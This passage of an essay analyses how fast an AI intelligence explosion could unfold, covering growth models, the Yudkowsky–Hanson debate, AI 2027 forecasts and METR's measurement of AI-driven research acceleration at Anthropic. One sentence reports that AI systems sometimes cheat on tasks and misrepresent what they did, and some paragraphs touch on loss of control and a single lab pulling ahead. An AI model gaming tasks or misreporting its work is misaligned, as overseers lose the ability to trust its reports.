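dI/dt = I·(1 + I)

with time in years. If the system starts at I = 0.1, it reaches the crossover (I = 1) after about 20 months. It takes about seven more months to become ten times as intelligent as it was then, and goes to infinity five weeks later. The rise is very steep, but it builds up continuously, and passing the crossover would not produce it if recalcitrance stayed constant.

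Bostrom also expected speed because of what he called a hardware overhang. If the last missing piece is a software insight, plenty of fast computers may already exist when someone finds it, so the new system could spread to them immediately. The effect could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If one researcher's daily work is equivalent to 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

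The figure of 500,000 comes from AI agents that spent up to eight hours on benchmark tasks. Those agents were not expert researchers, and an AI that is might need to reason at much greater length. The overhang produces a jump only if AI goes quickly from being nearly useless at research to doing all of it. If earlier systems can do part of the work, companies will already be running them on the same chips.

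### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this for several weeks in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project, perhaps a small one, could build an AI that improved itself until it overtook the rest of the world, and that this might take weeks or hours rather than decades. He called such a takeoff "FOOM".

His main argument was already that people had made all their progress with the same kind of brain, whereas an AI could improve its own thinking. He expected this self-improvement either to stall or to grow explosively, because a smooth rise slow enough for people to follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

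The standard growth model gives a wider range of smooth outcomes than this suggests. In the worked cases with r = 0.8 and r = 1.2, which lie on opposite sides of the threshold, a thousandfold gain takes 67 and 30 months respectively, far longer than a week. Yudkowsky's point is stronger for much higher returns, or for improvements that an AI can make without retraining.

Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people and firms, who copy, buy and sell each other's work, and that it rarely comes from one great insight. He thought a capable mind would likewise need a huge amount of accumulated knowledge and many useful parts rather than one great design. He expected a project that tried to make everything itself to fall behind competitors who traded.

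Robin Hanson used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In the 1960s Engelbart's laboratory developed the mouse and new ways of editing text, partly so that its staff could become better at developing tools. The work was very influential, but the laboratory never pulled far ahead of the rest of the computer industry. Yudkowsky answered that the self-improvement loop was too weak, because better text editing speeds up only a small part of a researcher's work and doesn't improve the researcher's brain. That is a good reply about Engelbart, but it also implies that a loop has to cover most of the work before it becomes powerful.

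Hanson also expected rapid change. He had argued that farming sped up economic growth roughly 250-fold and industry roughly 60-fold. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He expected this growth to spread across the economy instead of happening inside one machine or company. The two men therefore disagreed about where an explosion would happen at least as much as about its speed.

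In 2013, Yudkowsky returned to the question of whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed. Even if knowledge produces more knowledge, the country with the most of it doesn't pull further and further ahead of the others, because knowledge spreads across borders. An AI project, however, could keep its improvements to itself, and its improved system could start using them without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

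So far, AI companies have not kept their lead for long. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. This supports Hanson, but a four-month lag matters more when progress is faster. If progress became ten times as fast and copying still took four months, the leader would be ahead by an amount of progress that takes 40 months at today's pace. Ord argues more generally that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

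*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by researchers at Google, offers a newer argument on Hanson's side. It argues that earlier intelligence explosions in human history were social and that the next one will be too, and it rejects the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence. But an explosion can be both social and local if it comes from a society of millions of AI copies working together inside one company's data centres.

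Whether the change is sudden or gradual may depend on the type of feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers how each loop would affect the distribution of power. One company can run a software-only loop on chips it already has. A loop that includes chip factories needs suppliers in several countries, so more companies and governments would share in the gains, and the loop would be much harder to keep secret.

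### Christiano's argument for gradual takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument against a jump in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that many companies want powerful AI, so before anyone builds a system that is superb at AI research, someone will probably build a mediocre one, and then one that is slightly worse than the superb one. Companies will use these weaker systems because they are already valuable. Research will therefore have accelerated by the time the superb system arrives, and that system will be only modestly better than its predecessor.

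Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. It would also have large effects earlier than a fast takeoff would, because weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones existed.

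The obvious objection to gradual acceleration is Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans, which suggests that the step before the last one may be nearly useless. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, and that this ability improved quickly once evolution began to favor it. AI companies try to make every system useful, so they are unlikely to miss such a large improvement until the last step.

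I find Christiano's argument convincing as long as AI ability consists of many parts that are each useful on their own. But AI research could still require an ability without which the others are of little use, just as an engine won't run without an essential part. Recent experience supports his view, since AI systems wrote most of the code at leading AI companies before they could replace the researchers there. However, it doesn't rule out an essential ability that AI systems still lack and nobody has identified.

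A gradual takeoff can still arrive soon and end badly. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, and reports that he saw a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". Two months later, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. The article calls this timing an outlier even among people who worry about such disasters.

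### How partial automation can produce a steep rise

Christiano's weaker systems would automate AI research piece by piece. A simple example shows why that need not feel gradual. Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks that each take a person one day, and each task has to wait for the one before. If AI does a share s of the tasks instantly, only 1 − s of the original time remains, so the project runs

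1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI. Automating 50 tasks makes research twice as fast, automating 90 makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99 makes it 100 times as fast. The first task to be automated speeds up the project by only 1 per cent. The ninety-ninth doubles its speed, from 50 to 100 times the original, although it is no longer or harder than the first.

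The shape of the acceleration depends on how automation proceeds. The table gives the month in which research reaches each speed under three assumptions:

| Share automated | Research speed | One more task automated each month | Half of the remaining tasks automated each year | Automation speeds up along with research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | month 50 | month 12 | month 37.5 |
| 90% | 10 times | month 90 | month 40 | month 49.5 |
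| 99% | 100 times | month 99 | month 80 | month 50 |

With one more task a month, research takes more than four years to double in speed, and then goes from 10 to 100 times its original speed in nine months. The first 90 months produce about 19 years of research at the original speed, and the next nine months produce another 19. Nobody makes a breakthrough at any point, but an observer who looked only at research speed would notice little for years and then might well think something had suddenly changed.

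If AI instead takes over half of the remaining tasks each year, research speed doubles every year. The late rise disappears because the last few tasks take much longer to automate than the first few. This pattern seems more realistic if companies automate the easiest tasks first.

The last column adds feedback. Automation starts at one task a month, and its rate then rises in proportion to the speed of research, because automating a task is itself AI research. With feedback, research goes from 10 to 100 times its original speed in about 15 days. The process is mathematically continuous but would feel like a jump to anyone living through it. Christiano and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right, Christiano that weaker systems come first and Yudkowsky that the final stage takes weeks.

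This outcome needs several assumptions, and the final stage is very sensitive to them:

- Automated tasks take no time. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, automating 99 per cent of the tasks makes research 9 times as fast instead of 100.
- Nobody has to check the work. If checking an automated task takes 5 per cent of the time the task used to take, the speed at 99 per cent automation is about 17 times the original.
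- No task resists automation. If five of the 100 tasks still need people, research can never become more than 20 times as fast.
- Research involves no other waiting, such as training runs or queues for chips.

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, so checking their work is currently a serious problem. The example also measures the speed of research, not its results. If ideas get harder to find, research at 100 times its old speed brings less than 100 times as much progress.

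### Forecasts from growth models

Tom Davidson turned this kind of reasoning into a forecast in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. His "compute-centric" model defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. It assumes that getting from the first to the second requires a certain increase in effective computing power (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). The time needed is the size of that increase divided by the rate at which companies achieve it.

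If the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective computing power as the first, and effective computing power grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. In Davidson's model, takeoff is shorter because AI takes over more research and attracts more investment along the way. He gave about even odds that takeoff would last less than three years, and about one in four that it would last less than one. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a continuous process with no special insight could be over very quickly. The result depends heavily on the size of the gap between the two systems, which was largely a guess.

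In 2025 Davidson and Houlden simulated many possible futures to estimate how large a software-only explosion would be, starting from AI systems that can fully automate AI research. Three uncertain quantities mattered most: how much these systems speed up research at first, the returns parameter r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years. Ord notes that their approach can mix human and AI labour, with the AI share rising as AI becomes more efficient, so it does not have to begin with a sudden switch from one to the other.

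In September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, made a related calculation. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This doesn't require a sudden jump. They conclude that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

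They get this figure by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and calculate that nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast. The calculation does not account for any shortage of computing power or data.

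A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since the standard growth model assumes at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Lowering λ to 0.6 while keeping r the same (about 1.39) reduces λ − β to 0.17. The tenfold acceleration still happens, but takes about 37 months instead of 17.

The paper describes the value of r as very uncertain and current productivity gains as still below the threshold for an explosion, though probably getting close to it. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts also said that automating AI research could lead to an explosion, but this is little evidence of how long one would take.

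### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

The most detailed forecast belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw no good scenarios that played events all the way through. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the explosion into milestones:

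| Milestone | Forecast date (range) | Date in the scenario | Speed of AI research with AI's help | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
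| Artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000 times | none |

The method is to estimate how long people alone would need between two milestones and then divide by the speed-up from AI. At a constant 25 times human speed, 19 years of work would take about nine months. But the speed-up grows as the work proceeds. If it rises from 25 to 250 by a fixed percentage with each year of human work completed, the same work takes 3.6 months, close to the four months between the forecast dates.

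The arithmetic is simple, but nobody has data on how long people would need to get from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one. The forecast's estimates for the last step range from 2.4 years to a million. The date "December 2027" is only a small part of the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author worked on the scenario, describes it as something like an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median for the explosion to 2028 before publication.

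The authors later graded their own predictions. According to figures quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts, overall progress was 65 per cent of what they had predicted. Revenue at the leading AI companies had reached 80 per cent of the prediction and has since overtaken it. But "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research, was only 17 per cent of what the scenario called for. That shortfall matters more than the overall grade because the takeoff depends on uplift.

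The team then revised its forecasts in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups before that point. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo, after seeing what a new model could do, judged that AI would need to complete one-year tasks with 80 per cent reliability, rather than three-year tasks as he had previously thought.

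In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which task length corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. They began using coding uplift and revenue alongside task length, and their forecast dates hardly changed.

The forecasts changed a great deal in November, after METR estimated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a large speedup by then was less than 4 per cent. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They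 also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) gives July or September 2027, even without further acceleration. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The team also ran its existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman researcher is February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the median moved later.

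These methods are not fully independent, because several use the same METR estimate or figures from the same company. The filtered model deserves particular caution. Before filtering, it gave the observation a 4 per cent chance, so it may have the wrong structure, and discarding the simulations that disagree with the observation does not fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also warn that they wrote their update quickly and that it may contain errors, though probably none that would undermine its main conclusions.

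Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He points out that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to large differences in dates. In the partial-automation example, too, changing how the last ten tasks are automated moves the date of the hundredfold speed-up by years.

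Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of the real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's measurements implied. He attributes the gap to benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark over the messy tasks of real work.

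The steepest forecasts depend most on the assumption that AI will take over the last and messiest parts of research about as quickly as it took over the first. Four months of data from one company bear directly on that assumption, though they can't establish what will happen in 2027.

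## What has been measured inside AI companies so far

The companies that do AI research hold most of the evidence about how much AI speeds it up. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside check so far, after eleven weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

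### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, the computing power used for each kind of training, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their report at length.

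Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did earlier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement also takes other evidence into account. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

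METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the view that a lack of chips for experiments is about to stop the self-improvement loop. But METR is not confident in its finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to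 check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. There are some reasons to trust it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. According to thezvi, METR's team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the METR team, whose members had all seen the redacted evidence.

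### The index and the baseline

Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the method compares language models with each other. A task counts as difficult if the models do badly on it, even if people find it easy.

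According to Anthropic, its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 points a year on its version of the index. If METR's baseline was similar, growth is now about 26 points a year.

With so few models on the trend line, a single good one can change the slope. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which put it about five months ahead. If this was a one-time jump and progress otherwise continued at the old rate, the year that included the jump would still show a gain of 19.4 points, 1.4 times the usual amount.

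thezvi says that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still defend this interpretation, but that the unreleased models rule it out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training finished between July and October. They also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. The strongest evidence that the acceleration is continuing thus comes from models that nobody outside the company can test.

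The result also depends on the period used for comparison. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index, across all companies, began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so if Anthropic followed the industry's trend, the recent doubling of its rate of progress comes on top of an earlier one. However, METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 20 per cent higher than the baseline, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6.

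Thomas reports in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that when METR tried other methods of calculation, the estimate varied by more than the published confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval therefore understates the uncertainty, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a better guide.

Another problem is that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Benjamin Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that Anthropic's version probably includes more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's. Claude models do better at software engineering than their overall ECI scores would predict, so this mix would favour them. However, Epoch found this advantage in most generations of Claude, and a constant advantage raises every score without making the line steeper. The index would exaggerate the acceleration only if Anthropic's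 recent gains were more concentrated in checkable tasks than its earlier ones. That is quite possible, because companies can train models on these tasks by trial and error.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was still growing, but not at an increasing rate. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and stresses that this number is very uncertain.

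Suppose that progress is exactly twice as fast as before and that 80 per cent of the increase comes from AI. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure in their revised forecasts.

It is harder to show that AI caused the acceleration than to show that the acceleration happened, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved over the same year without Claude. The company also changed its methods, its data and the way it organised research. When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since then.

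Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more but, in McCandlish's summary, concluded that AI working alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic had already published two assessments of the danger from automated research. The first, from February 2026, relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

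The second report, from August, still rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the document, notes that Anthropic expressed less confidence this time because its best task-based tests had saturated and could no longer measure how much better a new model was. METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

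Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve. Crossing that threshold means progress has become much faster, which could happen long before a company reaches the self-improvement threshold, where progress would keep getting faster without additional help.

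### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, meaning code that staff had accepted into its software. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Neither figure measures how much better the next model will be.

Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It classified its research and development work by how much Claude contributed, and found that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed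 none of them autonomously.

Counting tasks can also mislead, because some tasks matter more than others. If Claude leads 26 routine tasks out of 100 while people choose the research direction, its share of the progress may be much less than 26 per cent. According to Anthropic's June account, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Those gaps seem to be narrowing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for the Claude models of 2025.

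OpenAI uses a different milestone, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this milestone. People direct the work and set the priorities.

OpenAI's own data show how much that direction matters. Naam notes that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human intervention only 86 per cent of the time. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length barely changed during the first seven months of 2026. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he would have expected about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long.

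These figures do not contradict the announcement. An intern who needs a correction every hour can still finish a three-day project and may save the supervisor a lot of time. But a fully autonomous loop would require many such tasks in a row. A system with an 86 per cent chance of completing each step unaided would complete a ten-step project unaided only 22 per cent of the time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably thinks this is a good use of chips that could otherwise run experiments. However, the share may have started from almost nothing, and OpenAI could be overestimating how useful the models are.

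### Why more code does not mean as much more progress

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. He assumed that each line is as useful as before and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

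How much extra code raises research output depends on how coding combines with the rest of the work. Suppose coding has a weight of one third in research, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else is 1. Eight times as much code then doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2). If coding has a weight of one half, output rises by a factor of 2.8.

The result is different if the other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding, and each finished piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even with instant coding, the researcher could at most double the number of finished pieces, which would take only twice as much code. A commenter on Kwa's post made this point about code output. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that coding can partly replace other work or that researchers are producing code they would not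 have bothered with before.

Another commenter described the second possibility from experience. Coding agents made product ideas easier to test, but good ideas turned up about as often as before. The extra tests are still useful, but they are probably less promising than the ones people would have chosen if each test had taken a week.

Code also varies in quality. If AI systems write twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the eightfold increase is equivalent to a fourfold one, and with a weight of one third for coding, research output rises by only about 60 per cent. Kwa makes a good argument that coding agents have more than a trivial effect, but showing that the effect exceeds a factor of two would also require measuring what the code achieves.

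### Why self-reported productivity is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In April 2026, researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By October, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort.

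It isn't clear what respondents mean by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding interpretation, in which Anthropic would be equally happy for its employees to keep their AI tools or to work without them but do everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, four times as fast. Redwood thinks it very unlikely that AI was already that valuable. Someone who finishes a four-hour programming task in one hour may sincerely report a fourfold gain even though the rest of their work takes as long as before.

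People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to do 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

That trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. In February, METR (2026) reported newer data suggesting that AI speeds programmers up. But the experiment had become hard to run, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and they tended to withhold the tasks where AI would have helped most. The lasting lesson of the 2025 trial is that people's beliefs about their speed differed from their measured times. A later METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below Anthropic's figures.

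If every employee really became 12 times as productive, research output would rise by a factor of only 2.3, assuming that labour has a weight of one third, in line with Ho and Whitfill's guess about spending, and that the elasticity of substitution is 1. The staff's answers are therefore compatible with METR's finding, as METR says of the surveys and interviews, but if people exaggerate, the answers are also compatible with many other rates of progress.

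### Counting discoveries and testing AI researchers

Research output matters more than effort but is harder to measure. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried to measure it in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a note METR published in August 2026. They examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. These records avoid the problem of self-reporting, but an unweighted count treats major and minor algorithms as equal, and AI companies keep many of their best algorithms secret.

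In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

Two case studies cannot establish a success rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the outcome fits Anthropic's statement that its models can carry out an experiment but are less good at deciding what is worth doing. It also fits the results companies publish with new models. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

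### The September calculation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, with no growth in staff or chips, as a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The paper sets the first quantity, the returns parameter r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It estimates the third quantity at 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and ECI scores, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. The condition then holds if the second quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

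With r = 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. At 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously, a gain of 4.5 points is just about enough to double research effort.

To estimate the actual gain per point, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was no conclusive evidence at the start of this period that AI made engineers more productive, but by the end Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in a survey. That is about 9 per cent per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold even if the survey is accurate, which the paper describes as very unlikely. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

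By October, staff did report a productivity multiplier of 12, but the models had improved further by then. If they gained about 13 points between April and October, in line with METR's growth rate, the increase from 4 to 12 works out at about 8 or 9 per cent per point, much the same as before. This assumes that Anthropic's index and Epoch's have similar scales. Taken at face value, the surveys show a large increase in productivity but no clear sign that each point now adds more than it used to.

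The paper's estimates of r and of the gain per point are both very uncertain, and the conclusion depends on them. For example, the paper cites one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year when it includes every stage of training. Keeping the same growth in research inputs, this would raise r from 1 to about 2.1. The table shows the strength of the loop under several combinations, with 1 as the threshold:

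| Effect of AI over the 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the research effort | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Twice the research effort | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Four times the labour, with labour a third of research effort | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Twice the labour, with labour a third of research effort | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Only one of the eight combinations exceeds the threshold. It uses the staff's full estimate, assumes that labour is the only input to research, and uses the highest rate of efficiency growth. The more cautious rows are easier to believe, but they all average over a period in which AI went from doubtfully useful to very useful in research. The paper argues that the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

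The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue has grown about tenfold a year. Even so, a company with that much more money can buy more of the research inputs that the software-only condition assumes are fixed.

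### Naam's estimate

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects rapid progress and superhuman performance in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. He doubts that the returns will stop diminishing without a major conceptual breakthrough.

The figure is plausible on the September paper's assumptions. If efficiency triples each year and labour is a third of research effort, the loop has a strength of 0.19 with a fourfold gain in labour and 0.09 with a twofold gain, so it would have to be about 5 to 11 times stronger. The paper's own comparison of 9 per cent with 15 per cent implies a factor of less than 2, mainly because it treats the staff's reported gain as a gain in all research effort. The paper acknowledges that this is generous, since labour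 is only part of what research requires.

Naam has a good reason for counting only part of the gain, but the correction may be too large. If AI systems also choose better experiments, as the *TasteVal* results suggest, they save computing power as well as labour, and a weight of one third underestimates their contribution. A higher r would also close much of the gap, since with r = 2.1 the factor is about 2.5 to 5 instead of 5 to 11.

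His evidence about autonomy is also less relevant to the strength of the loop than it appears. A 15-minute limit on unaided work shows that AI cannot yet run the research alone. But most of the acceleration at Anthropic has come from AI assisting people, and that help can increase even if the limit stays the same. Autonomy becomes more important the longer the acceleration continues, however, because a loop that includes people eventually runs short of them.

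Naam also stresses that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. A fivefold gap is less reassuring if the loop is getting stronger. If its strength doubled every year, that gap would close in a little over two years, and a tenfold gap in a little over three.

### What the doubled rate changes

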